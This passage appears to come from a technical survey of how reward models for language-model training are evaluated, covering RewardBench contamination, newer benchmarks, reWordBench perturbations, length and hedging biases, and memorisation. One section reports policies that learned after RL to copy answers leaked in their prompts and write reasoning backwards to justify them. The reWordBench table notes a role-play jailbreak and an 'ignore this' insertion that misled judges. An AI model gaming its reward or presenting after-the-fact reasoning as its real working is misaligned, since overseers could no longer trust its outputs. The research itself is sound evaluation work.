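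The prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset. Its creators gave Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct only the opening of a conversation and let it write the user's question. The RewardBench team suspected that the model had been trained on the benchmark's prompts and reproduced them. Some of the benchmark's prompts come from older public training sets, so the overlap could have arisen without anyone copying the benchmark.

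Liu and colleagues then ran the leaderboard team's script on their own data and on two other popular training sets. The script looks for runs of seven or more words in common.

| Training set | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork 80K, first version | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, second version | 460 | 445 |

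If the script ran on the 2,985 main items, more than a quarter of them had a match in Preference 700K. Some matches will be stock phrases. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that 4,957 pairs were removed for the second Skywork version, which equals the drop in the last column.

Retraining without the overlap raised RewardBench scores from 92.5 to 93.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that differed from the benchmark's. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that the same change lowered the two models' scores on the later RewardBench 2 by 1.3 and 0.5 points. Preference 700K had more overlap than the Skywork data, yet an 8-billion-parameter model trained on it scored only 86.9 on RewardBench.

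These small effects make sense because only the prompts overlapped. The Magpie answers came from a different process, and another reward model had labelled them, so the training data did not indicate which RewardBench answer was right. The familiar prompts weaken the claim that the test was out-of-distribution, but there is no sign that they inflated the scores.

Developers can also fit a benchmark that shares no prompts with their training data, by trying many training mixtures and keeping the one that scores best. After releasing their models, Liu and colleagues filtered the data further and reached 96.8 on RewardBench. They did not release the higher-scoring models at that point, partly because they could not tell whether the gain came from overfitting or from a better reward signal.

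### RewardBench 2: one right answer in four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) addressed these problems with new prompts and a harder format. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are unreleased questions that people had typed to chatbots and agreed to share. The team checked the prompts against twenty common language-model benchmarks and found no overlap. The answers come from 20 language models and from people.

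In five of the six domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones. These five domains are factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic ("Focus"), and following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers. For "Name a color of the rainbow", a reward model should score all seven colours above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. A model that meets both conditions would not push a policy towards saying "red" every time.

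A model that guesses gets 25%, compared with 50% on RewardBench, so the format lowers scores by itself. Suppose a reward model prefers the right answer to any single wrong answer 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it chooses correctly from the four with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

Real errors are rarely independent, because all three comparisons use the same score for the right answer. If that score is too low, several wrong answers may beat it at once. Random scores win each comparison half the time, so they would win all three 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time if the comparisons were independent, but the true figure is 25%. A model that wins each comparison 90% of the time could win all three on anywhere from 70% of prompts, if no two errors fall on the same prompt, to 90%, if the errors always coincide.

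Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B fell from 93.8 to 75.8. If a model chose correctly in 93.8% of pairwise comparisons, it would get three independent comparisons right 82.5% of the time. The change in format would then explain about 11 of the 18 points, and harder items would explain the other 7. This division is rough because the two tests cover different domains and the Ties domain has its own scoring rule.

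The top model in the paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scores 84.1 overall. It scores 98.4 on Focus and 96.7 on safety but only 66.3 on precise instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model prompted to act as a judge, scores 79.5 overall but does better on mathematics, with 89.8 against 77.6. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports 86.5 overall for a version trained on 40 million pairs. That version scores 97.8 on the original RewardBench, which leaves little room to tell strong models apart. These figures date from 2025, and newer models may have passed them.

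Small score differences in a single domain mean little. The precise-instruction domain has 160 prompts, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The overall score is a plain average of the six domains, so the 102 Ties questions count as much as the 495 Focus prompts.

Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, without tuning them to the new benchmark. Scores on the benchmark's two versions agreed more closely for these models than for other developers' models, which suggests that some developers had fitted theirs to the first version. The second version is now public too, so developers could also fit models to it.

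To label answers in the factual domain, the team had two language models judge each answer and kept those on which both agreed. The team spot-checked the results, but an error that both models made could still become a label. The benchmark also measures how well a reward model selects from a fixed list of answers, and Malik and colleagues found that a high score did not guarantee good RL training when the policy and the reward model had different origins.

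### Looking for pairs that divide reward models

Two strong reward models agree on most pairs, so a random sample contains few that could separate them. Luo and colleagues search for the exceptions. In their Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competition, ten reward models score five answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The answers come from a pool of 20 language models. Because reward models use different scales, the researchers rescale each one's scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models A and B and answers y₁ and y₂, the discrepancy is

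D = |[A(y₁) − A(y₂)] − [B(y₁) − B(y₂)]|

D is the gap between the margins by which reward models A and B favour the first answer over the second. If A puts the first answer ahead by 0.5 and B puts the second ahead by 0.4, D is 0.9. If both put the first ahead by those amounts, D is only 0.1. For each of the 45 possible pairings of reward models, the researchers keep the ten answer pairs with the largest D, and Claude Sonnet 4 chooses the better answer in all 450 cases. Judging every pair of answers would have taken 10,000 comparisons. A reward model wins a case when it picks the same answer as Claude and its opponent does not, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the wins into a ranking of the reward models.

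Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, agreeing with Claude on 91.6% of its cases. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in the RewardBench 2 paper, came last with 24.9%, two places below the small 2023 model that LeVine and colleagues had tested. The order was stable over five runs with new prompts and answers, whereas rankings based on randomly selected pairs varied much more.

The agreement rates rank these ten models against each other on unusual pairs, so a score of 24.9% does not mean that the model misjudges three quarters of ordinary pairs. When two reward models disagree, one of them must be right, so the total number of wins is fixed, and the ten rates average 49.9%. The rates would change if the opponents changed. The rescaling also adds some uncertainty, because one extreme score shrinks all of a model's other gaps and so affects which pairs the method selects.

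The ranking also depends on Claude's judgement of which answer is better. Luo and colleagues checked that judgement on 200 pairs, and Claude agreed with the majority vote of three language researchers 94.5% of the time. Two other language models agreed almost as often. But the paper's examples suggest that some disagreements between Claude and the reward models are about taste. One prompt asks what will happen if a lemming jumps off a cliff. Both answers say that the animal might survive a short fall and that mass suicide is a myth. A Skywork model preferred the shorter answer, while Claude preferred the longer one, which opens with "This is a fantastic question". Luo and colleagues count this as a reward model's bias towards brevity, but a reader in a hurry might also prefer the shorter answer.

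If the selected pairs mostly reflected Claude's taste, training on them should improve scores on other tests very little. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 such pairs and report that its RewardBench 2 score rose 3.1 points, from 56.8 to 59.9. But the six domain scores in their results average 58.0, which would make the gain 1.2 points. Scores improved on Ties and mathematics but fell by 5.4 points on Focus.

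### Four styles, each right for someone

Both versions of RewardBench treat an answer as right or wrong for its prompt, regardless of who is asking. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model changes its verdict when the user wants something different. For each starting prompt, language models write four answers in clearly different styles, varying in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another model reads all four answers and writes four new prompts, each meant to suit only one of them. For example, when the starting prompt asks what armed robbery is, a terse, formal answer is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual answer is paired with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each new prompt also has two paraphrases, so each of the 1,097 items contains four answers and twelve prompts.

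In this design, each answer is right for one of the four requests and wrong for the other three. A reward model that ignored the prompt and always preferred the longest answer would therefore choose correctly exactly 25% of the time and get exactly half of the pairwise comparisons right. The same is true of a model that always preferred the most formal or best-organised answer. To beat chance, a model has to use the prompt, which the reward model in LeVine and colleagues' experiment seemed to do very little.

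Zhou and Li tested 24 models and set-ups. The best result, 49.27%, came from Qwen3-235B, a large general model prompted to rank all four answers at once. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model with a scalar head, scored 49.16%. It got 69.97% of single comparisons right. If its errors were independent, it would choose correctly from four answers only 34% of the time, so its errors clearly cluster on the same items.

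The two models differed much more in consistency, the share of cases in which all three phrasings of a request produced the same ranking of the four answers. Qwen3-235B scored 16.34% and the Skywork model 57.95%. High consistency is good only when accuracy is also high, since a model that ignored the prompt would score 100%. Zhou and Li also tested two policies produced by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. As judges, these policies chose correctly only about 30% of the time, but their consistency was between 55% and 60%.

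RMGAP tests stylistic preferences that the user has more or less stated. Zhou and Li checked the mathematics and ran the code so that correctness would not decide the comparison, so a model could score well and still miss factual errors. All the items are in English, and language models wrote both the answers and the tailored prompts. People inspected a random 20% of the items, but the claim that only one answer fits each request depends largely on language models' judgement. A human score on the same items would help show how much of the missing half of the score is due to ambiguous requests.

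### When the tests disagree

At least four reward models have been tested on all three of RewardBench 2, RMGAP and the discrepancy competition. The table gives the overall score on RewardBench 2, accuracy on single comparisons in RMGAP, and agreement with Claude in the discrepancy competition, all in per cent.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RMGAP | Discrepancy competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 68.0 | 24.9 |
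| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 70.0 | 37.6 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 67.3 | 49.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 64.7 | 44.1 |

The two newest Skywork models lead on the first two tests and trail on the third. Luo and colleagues interpret the low ranking as a sign that fixed benchmarks overestimate how robust these models are. A difference in preferences could produce the same pattern. For example, if the newer models favour shorter answers than Claude does, they would be marked wrong on many of the contested pairs for that reason alone, while the preference would largely not show up in RMGAP because of its balanced design. Sorting the contested pairs by length, and by whether either answer contains an error, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

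None of these tests includes answers from a policy trained against the reward model under test. The answers come from many language models, so they are varied, but no one has optimised them to exploit a particular reward model's errors. The tests therefore cover new prompts, new writers and new criteria, but not policy-induced shift.

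## Do high benchmark scores come from surface patterns?

A reward model relies on surface patterns if its ranking of two answers changes when only their wording or layout changes, or stays the same after an edit makes the better answer the worse one. An ordinary benchmark can't detect either problem because it tests only one version of each pair.

Relying on a surface cue doesn't always inflate a reward model's benchmark score. Suppose a reward model marks down any answer that contains an exclamation mark. This raises its score only if exclamation marks are more common in the benchmark's wrong answers than in its right ones. If they are equally common in both, the penalty lowers the score. Attributing part of a score to a surface cue therefore requires evidence that the cue predicts the labels in that benchmark and that the reward model uses it.

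### Rewriting RewardBench

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench items in 28 ways that shouldn't change which answer is better. Most alterations affect both answers alike, so even one that makes the text uglier shouldn't reverse the ranking. Some follow a template, some imitate everyday noise such as typos, and some target mathematics, Python or safety items. The researchers tested seven scalar-head models and three generative judges, all near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024.

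The table shows nine of the alterations, with accuracy in per cent averaged over the ten models.

| Alteration | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and answers | 88 | 88 |
| Empty phrases such as "and true is true" added | 88 | 86 |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 87 | 83 |
| Chosen answer quoted above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 88 | 71 |
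| Prompt encoded by shifting each letter 13 places | 88 | 66 |
| Mathematics items: the two answers' formats swapped | 89 | 79 |
| Python items: "# bad" after every line of both programs | 91 | 89 |
| Python items: "# bad" after each line of the right program, "# good" after each line of the wrong one | 91 | 32 |
| Python items: each program followed by the other one | 91 | 43 |

Quotation marks and empty phrases did little to lower accuracy, while false comments brought the average well below chance. Comments don't affect what a program does, and adding "# bad" to both programs hardly mattered, so the models were responding to the difference between the labels. The last alteration gives both answers the same lines in a different order. Every program ends in a return statement, so the code added after it never runs. A model has to know this to tell the two answers apart, and most apparently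 didn't apply that knowledge. Individual models scored between 13% and 81%.

These two failures would matter a great deal in RL, because a policy could learn to write "# good" after its own code. But RewardBench's programs don't contain such comments, so the weakness can't have raised any reward model's score on the original items.

Other drops are harder to interpret. When a prompt tells the reader to ignore a passage and the answer repeats that passage, a careful person might also mark the answer down. With the encoded prompts, accuracy may drop because a model fails to decode the question. Accuracy was still 66%, and 62% when the letters moved two places, a cipher that is much rarer in training text. The larger models probably decoded some of the prompts. The rest of that accuracy presumably comes from the answers alone, which fits LeVine and colleagues' earlier finding that scrambling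 the prompts did surprisingly little harm. One model, GRM-Llama3-8B, got only 19% right with the two-place cipher, so the unreadable prompt reversed most of its choices.

Paraphrasing is closer to what happens in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct rewrite the prompts and answers in the chat and safety items. Accuracy fell from 91% to 75% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and from 92% to 82% for the 70-billion-parameter Skywork critic, a generative judge. Having the same model rewrite both answers removes most traces of who wrote them, so a reward model that relied on authorship would lose accuracy. But a paraphrase can also fix the flaw that made the rejected answer worse, and the researchers checked only on a small scale whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning. Fresh human labels on the paraphrased pairs would distinguish between these two explanations.

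Replacing letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets lowered scores more than paraphrasing did, to 59% for the same two models. The replacement completely changes the tokens, so the drop looks more like a failure to read the text than reliance on a shortcut.

The models also had different weaknesses. One of the safety alterations embeds a dangerous request in a role-play that forbids refusals. On it, the accuracy of Self-taught-evaluator-llama3.1-70B, a generative judge, fell from 91% to 8%, while that of the 70-billion-parameter Skywork critic fell only from 92% to 89%. For 18 of the 28 alterations, the scalar-head model that was most accurate on the original items was not the most accurate on the altered ones.

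Two of the starting figures look too low. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B got 79% of the unaltered items right in this experiment, although its leaderboard score is 94.3. QRM-Llama3.1-8B got 71%, though it ranks in the top ten. The leaderboard averages its sections differently, but that seems unlikely to explain gaps this large, so the results for these two models deserve less weight.

### Training on paraphrases

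If a reward model scores wording too heavily, one remedy is to penalise it for giving an answer and its paraphrase different scores. Wu and colleagues trained a model on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers from open-ended conversations, with the loss

L = (r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

where s is the rating, ỹ is a paraphrase of answer y, and α = 10. The first term fits the rating, and the second pulls the two scores together. The table compares this model with one trained on the ratings alone. The altered items combine all the alterations that apply to each section.

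| RewardBench section | Ordinary training: original | Altered | With paraphrase penalty: original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The accuracy drop on altered items roughly halved for the two chat sections, partly because accuracy on the original items fell. On Chat, the drop shrank by 7.4 points, as accuracy fell by 3.1 points on the original items and rose by 4.3 points on the altered ones. On Safety, the penalty lowered accuracy on both original and altered items, possibly because the training data contained no explicit safety examples.

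Oddly, the gains came mainly from alterations other than paraphrasing. On Chat Hard, paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 6.6 points for the ordinary model and 6.4 for the penalised model, while the other alterations lowered it by an average of 17.1 and 8.9 points respectively. The penalty seems to have made the scores less sensitive to many kinds of change. Some of the accuracy that the penalised model lost on the original items may have come from wording cues, but a penalty this strong also makes it harder to fit the ratings.

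The penalised model also chose better answers. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, used as a judge, rated its choices above the ordinary model's in up to 59% of comparisons. When the two chosen answers differed in length by at most three tokens, it still did so in 52% to 58%.

### Length against correctness

RM-Bench varies style and correctness independently to test how a reward model weighs one against the other, which altering both answers in the same way can't show. For example, a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question might each be written in a short plain version and a long formatted version. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect version gives four pairs. The styles match in two pairs, the correct answer has the advantage of length and formatting in the third, and the incorrect answer has it in the fourth.

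A judge that always picks the long formatted version would score 100% when style favours the correct answer, about 50% when the styles match and 0% when style favours the incorrect answer. A judge that considers only content would score the same in all three cases. Averaged over all four pairs, the style judge scores 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, built part of such a grid from grade-school mathematics problems. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each of five reward models preferred the correct solution to the incorrect one. The last column gives the results after correcting for length.

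| Reward model | Correct solution of similar length | Long correct solution | Long correct solution, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Allen AI's Llama-3.1-8B model | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |

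The DeBERTa model, from 2023, has the familiar bias towards longer answers. It couldn't tell correct from incorrect solutions when they were similar in length, so its score of 83.7% when the correct solution was much longer did not come from judging the mathematics. It would have scored well on a benchmark where the correct answers were always much longer.

The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, but this often made the models penalise length instead. Allen AI's model picked the incorrect solution in 44% of the pairs with a long correct solution (477 words, compared with 171 for the incorrect one), and in 19% when the lengths were similar. Picking the shorter solution is a mistake even if readers prefer brevity, because its answer is wrong. The experiment may overstate the penalty if the expanded solutions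 contain new errors.

This bias towards brevity makes it more plausible that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last in the discrepancy competition not only because it lacks robustness but also because it favours different qualities in responses.

### Removing a bias from the reward model's vectors

The correction works on the vector h that a scalar head converts into a score. Fein and colleagues averaged the vectors of the long correct solutions, subtracted the average for the short ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p along which long and short answers differ. They then removed that component from every vector:

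h′ = h − (p · h)p

Suppose the vectors have only two entries, p = (1, 0), and the scalar head's weights are (0.5, 1). A long answer with h = (1, 2) scores 2.5 and a short one with h = (3, 2) scores 3.5, so the model ranks the short answer higher. The correction changes both vectors to (0, 2), and both answers then score 2. This method needs no retraining, but it also removes any useful information that lies along p.

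This worked well for length, restoring most of the lost accuracy in three of the four newer models and removing the DeBERTa model's preference for long answers. On pairs of similar length, accuracy changed by no more than 0.7 points in any of the four newer models.

A second correction dealt with hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the right answer made the models choose it over a direct wrong answer less often, by 22.6 points on average. Before the correction, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B almost always preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged version of the same answer. On multiple-choice mathematics, it chose the hedged version in 0.7% of cases before the correction and in 60.2% after it.

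Before the correction, the model preferred the direct version of the right answer more than 98% of the time on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, whether or not it had ranked the options correctly. After the correction, it preferred the direct version 65.4% of the time when it had ranked the options correctly and 33.7% of the time when it hadn't. With the preference for a confident tone gone, the model's scores reflected its uncertainty about the answer instead of a new blanket preference.

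Position bias was harder to remove. When a prompt lists several options, even a scalar head's accuracy may depend on where the correct one appears. On multiple-choice mathematics, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for the DeBERTa model, but only from 17.2 to 16.0 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B, and it didn't fall for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

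### Sycophancy and familiar writing styles

The same approach failed for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions whose answers each reward model had ranked correctly and added a suggested answer to the user's message. When the suggestion was wrong, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B preferred it 24% of the time, compared with 31% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Allen AI's model.

Some of these errors may have little to do with agreeing with the user. Each model had got all of its questions right without a suggestion, so a correct suggestion should have left accuracy at 100%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to 89%, which suggests that extra text in the prompt can change a model's verdict regardless of what the text recommends. Allen AI's model still scored 99.6%, so its 58% seems to reflect actual sycophancy.

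Subtracting a single direction couldn't reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with their right ones or causing other damage. The researchers conclude that the vectors combine agreement and useful information. This is plausible, since an answer that agrees with the user is often good, and a reward model needs other evidence to recognise when it isn't.

The remaining bias is for or against the writing style of particular language models. To measure it, the researchers calculated how predictable each answer was to one language model compared with the median of nine others. An answer that is unusually predictable to Qwen, for example, reads like Qwen's own writing. They correlated this measure with the rewards for 4,800 answers to real users' prompts. Ignoring sign, the correlation averaged only 0.08 to 0.12, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction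 for individual language models. A correlation of 0.4 corresponds to 16% of the variation in how the answers rank. These correlations don't show that style affects the rewards, because some language models also write better answers than others.

### Reasoning worked back from a leaked answer

A surface pattern can extend over a whole argument. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied policies that had learned to exploit answers leaked in their prompts. In the mathematics prompts, what looked like the question number was the correct answer, and the code prompts began with an unexplained solution. After RL on these prompts, the policies often took the leaked answer and wrote reasoning that led up to it.

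The researchers then used two leading reward models, the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, to accept or reject a balanced mix of responses. A quarter of the responses had reached the right answer without using the leaked answer, a quarter had reached a wrong answer without using it, a quarter had copied a correct leaked answer, and a quarter had copied a false one. Responses counted as faithful if they didn't depend on the leaked answer. Among the accepted responses, accuracy exceeded average faithfulness by 9.4 percentage points in mathematics and 7.15 points in code. The researchers conclude that reward models favour reasoning written to justify a leaked answer, and suggest that such reasoning often reads more fluently than genuine working.

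The gap between the correct and faithful shares of accepted responses is weaker evidence of a preference for leaked answers than it looks. Half of the responses were correct and half were faithful, and the two properties were independent by design. A reward model that could recognise correct answers to some extent, but whose scores did not depend on how the policy had found them, might accept a set that was 59% correct and 50% faithful. That would produce a 9-point gap without any preference for leaked answers. The researchers also chose the acceptance threshold to maximise accuracy, which tends to widen the gap. Such a preference would show up as a faithful share below 50%, or as higher scores for copied correct answers than for honest ones. Fluency would have to be measured separately.

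Even giving copied and derived answers equal scores is a problem in RL, because a policy that copies leaked answers would receive as much reward as one that solves the problems. But a reward model that reads only the response can hardly be expected to detect that a sound argument was constructed backwards from a leaked answer. Whether the reward model's correct verdict rests on good reasons is a separate question from whether the policy derived its answer honestly.

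As a remedy, the researchers ran a detector that uses the policy's internal confidence, and whenever it flagged a response, they appended a sentence warning that the text probably didn't match the model's real decision process. The accepted responses became more faithful, and a plain warning worked better than one that gave a probability. But the reward models couldn't check the warning, so they were apparently responding to an unsupported label, much as the judges in *reWordBench* responded to "# bad".

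### Cues in RewardBench 2

The experiments so far show which cues can influence reward models, but the benchmark determines whether those cues could raise a score. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searched RewardBench 2 for surface features that predict which answers are right. A language model read examples without their labels and proposed patterns, each written as a short computer test, such as whether an answer contains a section heading. A statistical procedure then kept the patterns that predicted the labels in one part of the data and again in another.

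In the factual domain, 47% of answers with section headings were right, compared with about 24% of those without, a figure calculated from the odds ratio of 2.83. A judge that favoured answers with headings would therefore have a real but modest advantage on these questions.

The safety domain has much stronger cues. An apologetic refusal predicted the correct answer with an odds ratio of 161, and every answer that matched the pattern was correct. In the Focus domain, the main cues were length and formatting, and they predicted wrong answers. A model that penalises length would therefore gain points there, while one with the old bias towards length would lose them. In the Ties domain, answers much longer than their prompts were also more likely to be wrong. In the domain of precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the tests.

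A pattern that predicts the right answer isn't always a shortcut. In the Ties domain, the names of the Hogwarts houses predicted the right answer with an odds ratio of 3.6. Ravuru and Srivastava call this topic-specific noise, but the names would be the right answers to a question about the houses. Similarly, the right response to a dangerous request is often a refusal, usually worded as an apology. Length can also be related to quality, since a complete proof is longer than a bare result, and wandering off topic makes an answer longer.

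The search involved no reward model, so it shows which cues are available but not whether any model uses them. Classifiers tested in the same paper did not always appear to depend on the predictive features available to them. For a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the researchers found ten predictive features and edited each one out of the text to see whether two trained classifiers depended on it. One classifier depended on nine of the features and the other on six. In two datasets of film reviews, with five testable features in one and eight in the other, none of the features had a detectable effect on the classifier.

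On RewardBench 2, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores much higher on Focus and safety, where the cues are strong, than on precise instructions, where the search found none. But precise instructions may simply be harder. For example, a model that reads tokens instead of letters has difficulty checking that an answer never uses the letter u. The gap in scores therefore doesn't show whether the cues helped.

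### How many points the cues are worth

In the mathematics items of the original RewardBench, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under an "Answer" heading. A rule of always choosing the boxed answer would score 100% on these items and zero on the versions in which Wu and colleagues swapped the formats.

Suppose the format decides a share f of a model's verdicts and the content decides the rest with accuracy q. Then

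accuracy before the swap = f + (1 − f)q

accuracy after the swap = (1 − f)q

and the difference between them is f. The ten models averaged 89% before and 79% after, so the format decided about 10% of their verdicts, and q was 79 / 90 = 88%.

The format inflated the average score by less than 10 points, because the models would have got many of those items right anyway. If they had judged those items by content with the same 88% accuracy as the others, the average would have been 88% instead of 89%. If they relied on the format only when they would otherwise have guessed, the average without it would have been 84%. On these assumptions, the format raised the average by one to five points. The models varied widely. After the swap, InternLM2-20B gained one point and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B lost 23. The format may have raised the Skywork model's score by as much as 11 points. Even after the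 swap, models could still use the difference between human and machine writing as a cue.

The best evidence for RewardBench 2 comes from Fein and colleagues, whose corrections for length, hedging and position together lowered average accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%. No model lost more than 1.9 points. If these biases had been responsible for much of the scores, correcting for them should have lowered accuracy more. But the corrections may have missed part of each bias, because the researchers derived them from mathematics solutions and short factual answers. The effects of a cue that helps in one domain and hurts in another would also cancel out in the average. This might happen with length in Focus and a domain where the right answers are longer.

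Length also mattered little in best-of-N selection. With 64 candidates per prompt, the average absolute correlation between reward and length was 0.10 before the correction and 0.04 after it. On mathematics problems, the correction raised the accuracy of the selected answers only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The pairs of similar length are the most direct evidence that content matters. The four newer models preferred the correct solution in 75% to 85% of them. Both solutions in each pair answered the same problem and came from the same language model, so subject and authorship couldn't explain the preference. Correct solutions were slightly shorter on average, which could have helped a model that favours brevity. But such a model would have scored close to zero on pairs where the correct solution was nearly three times as long as the incorrect one, and the four newer models scored 56% to 71% on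 those. Incorrect solutions may have other visible signs, such as a muddled ending, but the newer models must have used something related to the quality of the mathematics.

Length, hedging, position and answer format therefore seem to account for a few points in most strong reward models' scores, and perhaps ten in the worst case on a single section. Memorised training pairs, which Verhoeven and colleagues studied, could add to a score in a different way. The effects of writing style and refusal phrasing are harder to estimate, because none of these experiments removed them from both the answers and the benchmark's labels. A high safety score could reflect an ability to recognise dangerous requests, apologies, or some of each. Pairing the same apologies with harmless requests, as part of the original RewardBench does, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

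## What do Bradley-Terry models learn that fails to carry over, and can training correct it?

A reward model can rank a training pair correctly because it has learned something general or because it has stored details of that pair, and its training accuracy is the same in both cases. Bradley-Terry training gives the model many chances to store details, because the loss stays above zero even on pairs the model already ranks correctly. Telling the two apart requires comparing the model with one trained the same way but without that pair.

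### Training with and without each pair

Verhoeven and colleagues made this comparison on two datasets of conversations between people and chatbots. PRISM has about 58,000 preference pairs from 1,400 users, and the part of Community Alignment they used has 137,000 pairs from about 770 users. They trained one reward model on each of 25 subsets of the data. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other 5. They left out whole users, so that a model couldn't learn someone's taste from one conversation and apply it to another.

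For each pair, they took the probability that a reward model gives to the user's choice and averaged it over the 20 models that had trained on the pair, then over the 5 that hadn't. The difference is called counterfactual memorisation:

memorisation = average probability after training on the pair − average probability without it

Suppose the 20 models give "Dolphin and shark." an average probability of 0.90 and the other 5 give it 0.35. Memorisation is then 0.55, and the models' success on this pair depends on having seen it. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.90, memorisation is 0.05, because the models would have ranked the pair correctly anyway. Averages of 0.15 and 0.10 also give 0.05, so interpreting the difference requires knowing both averages.

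On most pairs both averages were high, and strongly memorised pairs were rare. To see what distinguished these pairs, the researchers described every answer by 84 features, such as length, politeness and compliance with the request, and added the datasets' information about users and language models. A small network then used all of these features to predict both averages and the difference between them, which measures memorisation. On PRISM it explained 56% of the variation in the averages after training, 52% in the held-out averages and 39% in memorisation. A feature's importance is the average size of its contribution to these predictions. It measures association, so it can't prove that the reward model used the feature.

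### Clear choices, familiar authors and long answers

The clearer the choice between two answers, the more confident the models became after training on the pair, but clarity helped much less on new pairs. PRISM's users rated each answer from 1 to 100, and the gap between two ratings shows how clear the choice was. The average contribution of this gap was 0.35 for training pairs and 0.11 for held-out pairs. In Community Alignment, where the researchers had to estimate the gap from several users' choices on the same prompt, the figures were 0.83 and 0.38. Verhoeven and colleagues call this pattern a misallocation, arguing that a good reward model would handle clear choices with general rules and memorise the difficult ones.

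Part of the PRISM result may come from the training method, because the researchers included the rating gap in the loss for that dataset. But the same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where they didn't include it. The memorised pairs were also probably not easy for the reward models. If they had been, held-out performance on PRISM should have risen steadily with the gap, but it hardly changed except at the extremes. A choice can be obvious to the person who made it even when the reason for it is hard for a small model to learn.

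On PRISM, the identity of the language models that wrote the answers was even more strongly associated with memorisation. The reward models ranked the 21 language models much as the users did, so recognising which one wrote an answer helps within this dataset, and the reward models memorised the exceptions. Community Alignment removes this cue because one language model wrote all its answers. There, the clarity of the choice had the strongest association with memorisation. Characteristics of the users came second, mainly because of the second wave of recruitment described earlier. What the reward models learned about these particular language models and users is of no use on another dataset.

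Length and compliance showed the opposite pattern. Measures of length and complexity contributed 0.15 on training pairs in PRISM and 0.36 on held-out ones, so the reward models relied on them more for unfamiliar pairs. The models did well on new pairs when the user had chosen the longer, more complex answer, and badly when the user had chosen the simpler one. Training on an exception corrected the model's judgement of that pair but not its general preference for longer, more complex answers. Similarly, the models generalised readily to pairs where the user preferred an answer that did what they asked, but had to memorise those where the user preferred a refusal. A second analysis, which extracted features from the language model's own vectors, found the same pattern. In PRISM's most memorised pairs, the chosen answer was brief, sometimes a single word.

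When a policy is trained against a reward model, the reward model's general biases matter more than the preference pairs it has memorised. A bias towards longer answers affects the score of every answer the policy writes, whereas a memorised pair affects only the scores for that pair and perhaps a few similar ones.

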